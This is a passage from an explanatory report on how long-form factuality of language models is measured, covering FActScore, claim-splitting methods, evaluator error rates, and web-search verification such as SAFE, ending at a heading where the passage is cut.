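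The assumption of equal weight is harder to defend. One worked example given to InstructGPT is a sentence about a music producer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. It splits into ten claims, and three of them are only that Nelson, McGraw and Swift are artists. Each counts as much as the claim that the man is a producer. The total therefore depends on how finely the splitter divides a sentence, as well as on the sentence's content.

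Wikipedia also contradicts itself occasionally. The text of the page on Tim Fischer, an Australian politician, gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008.

A bigger worry is that Wikipedia leaves things out, especially about obscure people. The researchers took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about rarely mentioned people, all unsupported by Wikipedia, and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. If the same proportion held for the most obscure people, the share of ChatGPT's claims about them that are supported would rise from 16% to roughly 24%, still far below the 80% for famous people. This estimate is uncertain because 30 claims is a small sample.

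### The automatic version

At $4 an answer, few developers could afford to test every new model this way. Min and colleagues therefore automated the process:

1. A program divides the answer into sentences, and InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims after reading eight worked examples.
2. A search model picks the five passages from the person's Wikipedia page that best match the claim. Each has at most 256 tokens.
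3. An evaluator model reads the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?". If the program has access to token probabilities, it compares those of "True" and "False". Otherwise it looks for the words in the reply.
4. Optionally, a second test has to confirm a "True" verdict.

The second test hides each content word of the claim in turn and estimates its probability, given three passages from the same page. It uses a model that predicts a hidden word by comparing its context with the contexts of words in the passages, so a word that doesn't occur in the passages gets a probability of 0. The claim passes if the average probability is above 0.3.

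The second test helps when the evaluator model relies on a stereotype. Inst-LLaMA, a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The second test rejected it, using a passage that describes him as Canadian. But because the test averages the probabilities of the words, a claim with one false word can still pass. If three words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the false one had 0, the average would be 0.375, which is high enough to pass.

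The code that Min (2023) released was estimated to cost about $1 per 100 sentences to run, or 6 to 10 cents for a biography as long as those in the human study.

### How wrong verdicts cancel out

Min and colleagues mainly judge the automatic version by its error rate, the difference in percentage points between its score and the human score. They also report an F1 score for verdicts on individual claims, combining precision and recall in finding unsupported claims. Each cell below gives the results for biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, in that order.

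| Evaluator | Error rate (points) | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 / 8.3 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 45.0 / 25.7 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 39.6 / 31.7 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 25.4 / 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 / 6.8 / 0.8 | 87.5 / 80.2 / 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages and second test | 5.2 / 4.7 / 8.7 | 86.6 / 77.8 / 60.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 14.1 / 17.1 / 0.1 | 78.7 / 61.9 / 51.1 |
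| Inst-LLaMA with passages and second test | 1.4 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 83.2 / 70.5 / 53.3 |

The passages make a large difference. Without them, ChatGPT labeled most claims as supported and scored its own biographies at 90.1%, while people scored them at 58.3%.

The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but no single evaluator achieved that for all three systems. Staying below 2% requires Inst-LLaMA with both tests for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a version without the second test for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model would already need the human score to know which version to choose. The researchers recommend running both ChatGPT with passages and Inst-LLaMA with both tests.

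The error rate is also a weak measure of an evaluator. Random guessing has an error rate of only 7.5 points on InstructGPT's biographies, because it accepts about half of the claims and people accepted a little under half. Suppose that people accept 60 claims out of 100 and reject 40. One evaluator wrongly accepts six claims and makes no other mistakes. Its score is 66%, an error of 6 points. Another wrongly accepts 15 claims and wrongly rejects 15 others. Its score is 60%, so its error rate is 0 despite 30 wrong verdicts. The F1 shows the difference, at 0.92 for the first evaluator and 0.63 for the second.

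Something similar happened in the real data. The lowest error rate in the table, 0.1, came from Inst-LLaMA with passages on PerplexityAI's biographies, but its F1 there was 51.1, which means it made nearly two wrong verdicts for every unsupported claim it caught. ChatGPT with passages judged single claims better for all three systems, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its averages were too high.

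Min and colleagues examined 30 of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and found that in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. For example, to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, an evaluator may need to read the actor's whole page and notice that the film is missing. Evaluator models can now read a whole page at once, which should help them avoid this kind of error.

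A stable bias matters less when comparing models. The researchers had 12 models write about 500 other people and scored the answers with both recommended versions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, but the scores themselves were far apart. GPT-4 scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as the evaluator and 59.9% with Inst-LLaMA and the second test. Three pairs of models with close scores also changed order, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A FActScore therefore means little unless the evaluator is known, and a gap of one or two points between models may depend on which evaluator was used.

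People who want to correct an answer need the verdict on each claim to be right. In a further experiment, researchers had ChatGPT correct its own biographies using Wikipedia passages. It scored 43.9 at locating the errors, slightly below the 45.5 of a program that altered a quarter of the words at random. When it also received the human verdict on each claim, its score rose to 63.5. The experiment didn't test whether automatic verdicts would help as much.

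The researchers also tested the method on ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers on language processing. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%, an error about as large as for biographies.

### Irrelevant claims lower only the human score

The fact-checkers used three labels, but the formula has only two outcomes. The published percentages imply that irrelevant claims count against an answer, just as unsupported claims do. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and dividing its supported figure of 50.0% by 85.8% gives 58.3%, its reported score, so the denominator must include the irrelevant claims. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other two systems.

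Excluding irrelevant claims would raise the scores to about 49% for InstructGPT, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for PerplexityAI. More than half of PerplexityAI's lost points therefore came from irrelevant claims rather than unsupported ones.

The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label. The released code gives each claim a single true-or-false value, `is_supported`, and an answer's score is the average of these values. In the road-salt answer from the beginning of this report, people would label the freezing-point and sodium-chloride claims as supported, the any-temperature claim as unsupported and the seasoning claim as irrelevant, for a score of 2/4. The automatic version would give 3/4 if the evaluator accepted the seasoning claim.

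A sentence from the study shows the same problem. It listed television shows that it said the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in. The fact-checkers supported four of its eight claims and rejected two, each of which said she had appeared in a particular show. They labelled the remaining two, which said that each of those titles is a TV show, as irrelevant. The human score is therefore 4/8. An evaluator that agreed with the fact-checkers on the first six claims but accepted the last two would give 6/8, crediting the sentence for details about shows she wasn't in.

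The fact-checkers also corrected the text as they went, and they were instructed to label a claim irrelevant if a correction had made it redundant. For example, if they had corrected the name of an actor's first film and a later sentence truthfully mentioned the same film, the later claim counted as irrelevant. This makes sense for editing, but it penalizes the model for a true and relevant statement.

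The missing label may be one reason why ChatGPT with passages overestimated the scores, though the overestimate was smallest for PerplexityAI, which had the most irrelevant claims. Many of those were about the wrong person. For instance, when asked about John Estes, PerplexityAI described the actor William Estes. The evaluator would probably reject such claims even without that label, since it gets passages only from the page of the person in the prompt. But this restriction also means it will miss support on other Wikipedia pages, which the fact-checkers could use.

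The code differs from the published formula in other ways:

- By default, it reduces the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, multiplying it by $e^{1-10/n}$ for $n$ claims. With four claims the factor is 0.22, so the road-salt answer would drop from 0.75 to 0.17. The biographies in the study were mostly long enough to avoid this penalty, and the program also reports the score without it.
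- It doesn't look for refusals unless the user turns that feature on. A refusal can then count as an answer if the splitter extracts any claims from it.
- When the evaluator's reply contains neither "true" nor "false", the claim counts as supported unless the reply includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information".

Anyone comparing a new score with a published one therefore needs to check the settings as well as the evaluator model. Later adaptations still give each claim one of two labels. *IUQ* (2026), for example, retrieves Wikipedia passages much as FActScore does, then has GPT-4o label each claim correct or incorrect.

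### OpenFActScore

Both recommended versions of FActScore use OpenAI's InstructGPT to split answers, and the original LLaMA weights have become hard to obtain. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) adapts the code so that any model on Hugging Face can split answers and verify claims. It tests four families of open models on the data from the human study. The table shows the scores each model produced as the evaluator.

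| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Gemma's total error of 12.2 points is close to those of the original evaluators, 12.7 for ChatGPT with passages and 11.7 for Inst-LLaMA with both tests. Olmo accepted far too many claims. The paper's text misstates the direction of some of these errors, but the scores are clear. Lage and Ostermann report no F1 for single verdicts, so Gemma's result could include errors that cancel out too. Qwen's score was almost perfect for InstructGPT but off by 18.9 points for PerplexityAI, which is a reason to suspect that errors cancel out in some cases.

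Lage and Ostermann tested the splitting by using BERTScore to compare each model's claims with the claims that people had corrected. Gemma scored 0.867, Olmo 0.864 and Qwen 0.619, with Qwen's score lower partly because it tended to write out its reasoning. The comparison used the best match among the corrected claims, so the scores are little help in detecting whether a model left claims out or repeated them.

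The final version uses Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to verify them. Lage and Ostermann preferred Olmo for splitting because its training data is public and it was almost as good as Gemma. They ran this version on biographies by ten of the models that Min and colleagues had tested, and its scores correlated above 0.99 with those of both original versions. It ranked the models in exactly the same order as the original ChatGPT version. This is encouraging, but the models varied so widely, from GPT-4 to very weak ones, that most sensible evaluators would rank them roughly correctly.

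The scores were considerably lower. GPT-4 got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the original versions. Gemma had scored two of the three systems slightly too high when checking human-corrected claims, so it probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. The claims Olmo produced are a more likely cause, although the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

### Newer models on the same task

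OpenAI used FActScore's prompts to test its GPT-5 models, but replaced the rest of the method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 lists the claims relevant to the prompt, then checks them on the web in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. The results are the share of claims with errors. The middle column comes from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and the right column from its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

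| Subject model | Errors without web access (%) | Errors with web access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | not given |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 |

Models have clearly improved at writing biographies since 2023, when people found no support for more than a quarter of ChatGPT's claims. However, the 3.7% doesn't translate into a FActScore of 96.3%, because the web supports more claims than Wikipedia does, o3 leaves out irrelevant claims before scoring, and some claims are rated "unsure". The charts don't show how many claims each model made or how often it declined to answer. Shorter or more cautious answers could partly explain why GPT-4o, though older than o3, made far fewer errors without web access.

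Another set-up made newer models look much worse than those of 2023. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) used the same 183 people and Wikipedia, but a different splitter and their own evidence retrieval. Factual precision was 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the highest score among the six models tested. Most of the failed claims were missing from the evidence rather than contradicted by it. The researchers extracted an average of 11.4 reference facts per person from the evidence, while each model made at least 2.5 times as many claims. The low scores therefore probably reflect gaps in the evidence more than errors in the biographies.

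Small models still make many mistakes when they write from memory. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), Qwen-3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, had a factual precision of 41% on English biographies and 27% on Hindi ones. It made about 12 or 13 claims per person, fewer than half as many as InstructGPT did in 2023. The precision figures pool the claims from all the biographies, so they aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 42.5%.

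## How splitting an answer into claims changes the result

Different splits of the same sentence can produce very different FActScores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. The table gives the sentence's factual precision under five possible splits, assuming a perfect verifier.

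| Claims about Babbage | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four, and he was a person | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| He was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Every claim in the table follows from the sentence, so checking each claim against the sentence would reveal no fault in any of the splits.

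Real answers show a similar effect. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same biographies against Wikipedia twice, once by sentence and once by claim. For GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of the claims passed but 53% of the sentences did. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 65% and 35%. Some of the gap exists because the researchers excluded subjective claims but kept subjective sentences. Most of it probably exists because sentences contained about five claims on average, and one false claim is enough to fail a sentence.

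### How much the score depends on the splitter

In their main experiment, Wanner and colleagues used the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, and changed only the splitter while keeping the verifier the same. Most of the splitters were prompts for GPT-3.5, with different instructions and worked examples. One prompt used new examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Another splitter cut up sentences with a grammatical parser and used GPT-3.5 only to turn the pieces into readable sentences.

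| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the original sentence (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98.1 | 33.0 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9 | 33.8 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2 | 35.3 |
| FActScore's examples, other instructions | 32.9 | 97.2 | 34.9 |
| Parser, then GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 86.0 | 24.1 |
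| Examples based on Russell | 43.5 | 96.0 | 33.0 |

Wanner and colleagues conclude that FActScore is sensitive to the splitter, but the table only partly supports this. The WiCE prompt and the Russell examples gave the same average score, although one produced more than twice as many claims as the other. This can happen because precision is the share of claims that are supported, which stays the same if a splitter divides true and false material equally finely. The five prompted splitters were within 2.3 points of each other on average, and only the parser, which often produced nonsense, scored far from the rest.

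Some models' scores varied more between splitters than the averages did. Alpaca 13B scored 35.1% with the WiCE prompt and 40.8% with FActScore's. Yet the order of the 12 models was the same with FActScore's prompt as with the Russell examples. The parser put GPT-4 third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. A developer who uses one reasonable splitter for every model can therefore trust large differences between the models' scores, but shouldn't compare them with scores calculated using another splitter.

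To choose between splitters, Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that follow from the original sentence. The Russell examples scored 42.3 and FActScore's prompt scored 31.7. A splitter scores higher if it divides sentences finely and covers all of their content, but also if it repeats itself. If it produced "Babbage was a mathematician" and then "Babbage worked as a mathematician", both claims would count.

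Splitting a text into more claims can also make the verdict worse, depending on how the evaluator combines them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) tested two splitting prompts with the same small model and measured how often the final verdict on a text was right. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and a balanced accuracy of 64.3%. The prompt from VeriScore, a later method, produced an average of 8.3 claims and a balanced accuracy of 69.6%.

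In the tests on sentences and short passages, a text passed only if all its claims did, so an accurate text was more likely to fail if it was split into more claims. Suppose that a verifier judges each true claim correctly 97% of the time and that its errors are independent. An accurate sentence would pass 91% of the time if split into three claims but only 72% of the time if split into 11. An evaluator that averages the verdicts, as FActScore does, doesn't have this problem.

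Magomere and colleagues then trained a splitter, rewarding it for well-formed claims and for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict. It produced 8.1 claims per text and had an F1 of 71.8, two points higher than VeriScore's prompt. An earlier trained splitter produced 1.7 claims per text and had an F1 of 65.9, but it used different models, so the number of claims may not explain the difference in F1.

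### Opinions, advice and trivia

Answers to everyday questions, unlike biographies, often contain advice, comparisons and opinions. FActScore's splitter turns all of this into claims, as does SAFE, a 2024 successor that checks claims with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lists some of the claims SAFE extracted, such as "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also extracted four overlapping claims from a sentence about a museum: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world.

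Such claims can raise or lower a score. No source will confirm that somebody's grandfather assembled a television, so that claim counts against the answer. "Longwood House is a place" is bound to pass, so it raises the score without adding useful information. Because the claims about the museum overlap, a single opinion can also count against the answer twice.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. The splitter takes one marked sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after it. For question answering, it also takes the question. It leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinions. If the road-salt answer had included "You should always keep a bag in your car", VeriScore would skip that sentence. It would keep "Salt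 also seasons food", because that claim is verifiable even though it is irrelevant to the question.

Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and fiction. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of the 360 comparisons (93%). However, Song and colleagues had told them to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's last step, which discards claims that aren't worth checking. They say that this step also removes verifiable claims, but it might have removed some of SAFE's worst claims too. The result is therefore good evidence that VeriScore selects claims as intended, but weaker evidence that it is better than the complete SAFE method.

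VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 1.71 in answers to ELI5 questions, but only 0.03 in short stories, which is also encouraging.

Filtering claims can also remove ones that matter. In *VETSCORE*, a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on medical answers in which VeriScore often omitted claims, while FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented ones. They do not filter claims, because the verifier cannot check a wrong dose if the splitter has discarded it. Their texts also contain few opinions, so a filter would have helped less.

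### Claims that lose their context

A claim often depends on the sentences around it for its meaning. FActScore's splitter extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore can still check this claim because it searches only the Wikipedia page of the person in the prompt. An evaluator that searches the web for the claim can't determine whose credits to look for.

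Decontextualisation solves this by rewriting the claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. Replacing pronouns is the easy part. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) includes a program that does this, for example by changing "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" to "Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". But a name can also be ambiguous. "Fischer was born in 1946" is true of Tim Fischer, the Australian politician, but false of Gerhard Fischer, who patented a metal detector.

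Adding too much detail to a claim causes a different problem. "Tim Fischer, the Australian politician, was born in 1946" is already clear. Adding that he became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 makes it no clearer and introduces a second date that could be wrong. If the verifier can't confirm the appointment, it may reject a correct year of birth. If the splitter adds the same detail to every claim in the answer, an error in that detail could even lead the verifier to reject them all.

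*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that the smallest possible claims are the wrong unit. It proposes that each claim should make sense by itself, with as little added information as possible. The paper's method for writing such claims balanced small additions with accurate verification when the original text was ambiguous.

*DnDScore* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the study of splitters, addresses the problem during verification. The verifier receives the short claim with its context but judges only the claim. For Fischer, the verifier would use the added words to identify which man to look up, and a mistake about the embassy wouldn't count against the claim about his year of birth. The researchers also compared combinations of splitting, rewriting and verifying, and found that the choice of combination affected the scores.

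Song and colleagues rewrite claims while extracting them, which avoids a separate, expensive step, but some of the extracted claims are still vague. One was that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019. The human verifiers couldn't settle it because it didn't specify which review.

### Splitters that add or lose meaning

The splitter can also make mistakes when it rewrites a sentence as claims, and the evaluation then counts these mistakes against the subject model. For example, the parser in Wanner and colleagues' experiment turned a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil".

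To fix this, they first check each claim against the sentence it came from and discard it if it doesn't follow. They then check the remaining claims against the knowledge source. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average FActScore from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while InstructGPT's rose only from 43.6% to 44.0%.

Much of ChatGPT's gain probably came from removing claims that the splitter had extracted from refusals, so the gain may not mean that the splitter had misread ChatGPT's biographies more often. The data included refusals, such as replies that the model had no information about the person, and the splitters processed these as if they were biographies. In the original human study, ChatGPT had refused far more prompts than InstructGPT.

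Missing content is harder to detect, because there is no faulty claim to find. If a splitter leaves "food critic" out of the Babbage sentence, the subject model isn't penalized for inventing it. Tran and colleagues measure part of this problem by counting the names, dates and numbers in a sentence that reappear in its claims. In their tests, splitters kept 94% to 100% of these details on social-media text and Wikipedia, but as few as 82% on news text.

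They also use a program to fix compound claims, which still contain several assertions. The program finds these claims with a grammatical parser and splits them between assertions. This reduced the share of compound claims by between 47% and 100%, depending on the model and the dataset. A large reduction is unsurprising, though, because the same parsing rules determine where to split and which claims count as compound. Asking the language model to repair its own claims was less dependable because the model could introduce new compound claims while fixing old ones.

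Some sentences are ambiguous. For instance, "The council told the contractor that it had to stop salting" might mean that either the council or the contractor had to stop. If a splitter guesses wrong, the verifier will check a claim that wasn't in the subject model's answer. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), first tries to resolve the ambiguity using the question and the surrounding text. It extracts claims only if it is confident of the intended reading, and otherwise leaves the sentence out.

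Metropolitansky and Larson evaluate splitters on whether the claims follow from the source, cover its verifiable content, and keep the context a fact-checker needs. Their own splitter, Claimify, did better than earlier methods on these tests. Claimify skips ambiguous sentences, so an evaluator that uses it doesn't penalize a model for writing them and should report how many it skipped.

### Conditions and links between facts

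Some sentences lose their main claim when they are split. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. A splitter could extract "Andrew Johnson was impeached", which is true and easy to check, but the claim worth checking is the one about the precedent.

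A connecting phrase can be the only false part of a sentence. "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, which is why it also seasons food" combines two true statements with a false explanation. Splitting it into those two statements drops the explanation and gives a precision of 1.

Scoring is unfair whether a splitter drops a claim's conditions or keeps them in the claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter drops the year and the exclusion, nobody can check the resulting claim properly. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, but then a mistake in the year alone lowers the model's score as much as getting every part wrong.

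TriQua separates a claim into a core and its conditions. The core consists of a subject, a relation and an object, here France, "has population of" and 64.5 million. The year and the exclusion are attached to it as labelled qualifiers. The verifier sees them all together, so it has the context, and it marks which part is wrong. The core and each qualifier then count as one unit each in the score:

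$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas VeriScore would give it 0. The program counts repeated units only once, so if it attaches "played for Corinthians" to both trophies that Ronaldo won there, the answer gets credit for that detail once.

Partial credit can be too generous. "Road salt works at any temperature" might be split into the core "road salt works on ice" and the qualifier "at any temperature", and score 1/2 because only the core is true. But the false qualifier makes the sentence useless to a driver at −25 °C.

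Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. With their main evaluator model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which also uses subject-relation-object triples but has no qualifiers. TriQua had the smallest error with all five evaluator models they tried, but its lead over VeriScore was always under one point. The human scores came from FActScore's short claims, which gives an advantage to methods that count details separately. Biographies also rarely contain the complicated conditions that TriQua was designed for, so the test gives little evidence of how well it handles them.

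Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, avoid splitting where they can. Their method first discards sentences that contain nothing to check. For each remaining sentence, a model lists the pairs of entities that the sentence links, such as a scientist and a discovery. These pairs form a graph, with the entities as points and the links as lines:

1. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the evaluator checks the sentence whole.
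2. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence still in view.
3. If the evidence contradicts any link, the sentence fails. If the evidence supports them all, it passes.
4. If some links remain uncertain, a model turns them into new claims that include the necessary context, and the evaluator searches for evidence again.

The graph is a crude measure of complexity because it doesn't capture negation or how certain the writer sounds. But it only determines which route a sentence takes, and the verifier receives the sentence itself on both routes. Wang and her co-authors tested the method on 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers and on two specialized datasets. ElementCheck had the best average score across the five groups of evaluator models.

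But each sentence gets a single verdict, so a sentence with four true details and one false one fails, as it would have before FActScore introduced partial credit. That may suit an editor who wants to know which sentences to fix, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much of an answer is true.

### True claims that add up to a false account

Even a perfect splitter and a perfect verifier can approve a false answer, because they check each claim separately, and claims that are true separately can be false together. Suppose two women are called Anna Berg, one a chemist from Oslo and the other a skier who won a World Cup race in 1998. A model writes, "Anna Berg is a chemist from Oslo. She won a World Cup race in 1998." A knowledge source that covers both women supports each claim, but neither woman fits the whole description.

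In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested biographies by models that had looked up documents first, and found that four widely used open models tended to mix up people with the same name. FActScore overestimated how factual these biographies were. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, takes into account whether claims that appear to describe one person are true of the same person. The open models scored more than 10% lower on it than on FActScore.

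Decontextualisation could catch some of these errors, but only if the added words come from the answer. The claim "Anna Berg, the chemist from Oslo, won a World Cup race in 1998" would fail. If the splitter instead used information from outside the answer to write "Anna Berg, the skier", it would correct the model's mistake and the claim would pass.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error in the order of events. Imagine that a council stopped salting a steep road in December and crashes there increased in January. An answer that says "Crashes on the road increased. The council then stopped salting it" reverses the order and suggests that the council was reacting to the crashes, when its decision may have caused them. Splitting the answer into "Crashes on the road increased" and "The council stopped salting the road" removes the word "then", so both claims pass.

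Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) introduced a benchmark called MontageLie in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. It contains deceptive texts that rearrange true statements from a source without inventing any. Methods that check separate claims and LLM judges that read the whole text all had an area under the ROC curve below 65% when distinguishing these texts from honest ones, where guessing gives 50%. The poor results of the whole-text judges suggest that splitting isn't the only cause of the errors. Their method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the facts and did more than 8% better than earlier claim-based methods.

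MontageLie's texts are deliberately deceptive, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary answers arrange true statements in misleading ways. This problem matters more if a developer trains a model to get high claim-based scores, since the training wouldn't discourage it.

### Why manual checks find few errors

Two manual checks published in 2026 make splitting look much more reliable. Bouchard and colleagues examined 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and 13 (3.2%) were accurate but impossible to understand on their own. Gemini also missed three claims.

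Kartáč and colleagues checked how Gemini 3 Flash had split 120 segments, most about a sentence long, from veterinary answers into claims. They found faults in 11 of the splits, or 9%. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun unresolved, and one contained an uninformative claim. They corrected these splits by hand and scored the 11 segments again. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.07 on average, or only 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. Only three segments changed by more than 0.1.

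Better models probably explain part of the contrast with earlier work. Wanner and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and their worst-performing splitter relied on a parser, which a developer would not choose today. Kartáč and colleagues also gave the splitter everything since the last heading as context, whereas FActScore's splitter gets one sentence at a time.

The texts were also fairly easy to split. Bouchard and colleagues used biographies and factual descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and the veterinary answers contained few opinions. Neither check included rambling explanations like those people post on ELI5. Both samples were small, and two of the paper's authors did the first check.

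The checks mostly measured whether the claims matched the text, and the older prompted splitters also did well on that. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, 98% of claims from the WiCE prompt and 96% of those from the Russell examples followed from the original sentence, yet one splitter produced less than half as many claims as the other. Even with an accurate splitter, evaluators must decide how finely to divide a sentence, whether to count trivia, and how to treat a true statement with a false condition. Kartáč and colleagues found splits that weren't fine enough, but correcting them meant applying the researchers' own standard of a complete split.

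The manual checks therefore support using a current model to split factual text into claims, especially for finding errors in an answer. They don't make scores from different splitters comparable. They also couldn't have detected that different people named Anna Berg had been merged, because each claim about Anna Berg matches the answer exactly.

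## Verifying claims by searching the web

FActScore can check biographies against Wikipedia because each prompt names a person who has a page there. Most questions don't correspond to a single page. A good answer about road salt might draw on chemistry, highway maintenance and what a particular town pays for salt, and an accurate answer about last week's snowstorm might include details that nobody has added to Wikipedia yet. An evaluator that uses only Wikipedia would count many of these claims as unsupported, so FActScore's successors search the web instead.

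### SAFE, step by step

Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model carries out each step:

1. It splits each sentence of the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that the claim makes sense without the rest of the answer.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
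4. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and writes another query in light of them, up to five times.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the prompt for the last step. The evidence must strongly imply the claim but doesn't have to state it outright. The model summarizes the evidence, reasons step by step and restates the claim before it gives a verdict.

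In the road-salt answer, the second sentence is "Road salt is usually sodium chloride, and it works at any temperature." Splitting it produces the claim "It works at any temperature", which is useless as a search query. Rewriting might turn it into "Road salt made of sodium chloride melts ice at any temperature." That claim is relevant to the question, so it stays, whereas "Salt seasons food" should be dropped. The searches might then go like this (the queries and results are invented, but the facts about salt are real):

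| Query | Most useful result | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| does road salt melt ice at any temperature | a shop's page: "melts ice fast, all winter long" | seems to support the claim but gives no temperature |
| lowest temperature at which sodium chloride melts ice | a chemistry page: the strongest brine freezes at about −21 °C | the claim is false |
| road salt in severe cold | a road agency's page: salt acts too slowly to be useful well above −21 °C | the claim is false, and the practical limit is higher |

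An evaluator that stopped after one search might have accepted the claim. The second query works better because it is a search for the limit and doesn't repeat the claim's wording.

The relevance check can also discard important content. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE discarded the definition of a priori knowledge when checking an answer that explained the term. They also judged 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from another answer to be faulty, but this was only one answer, and they were arguing for a rival method.

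### The LongFact prompts

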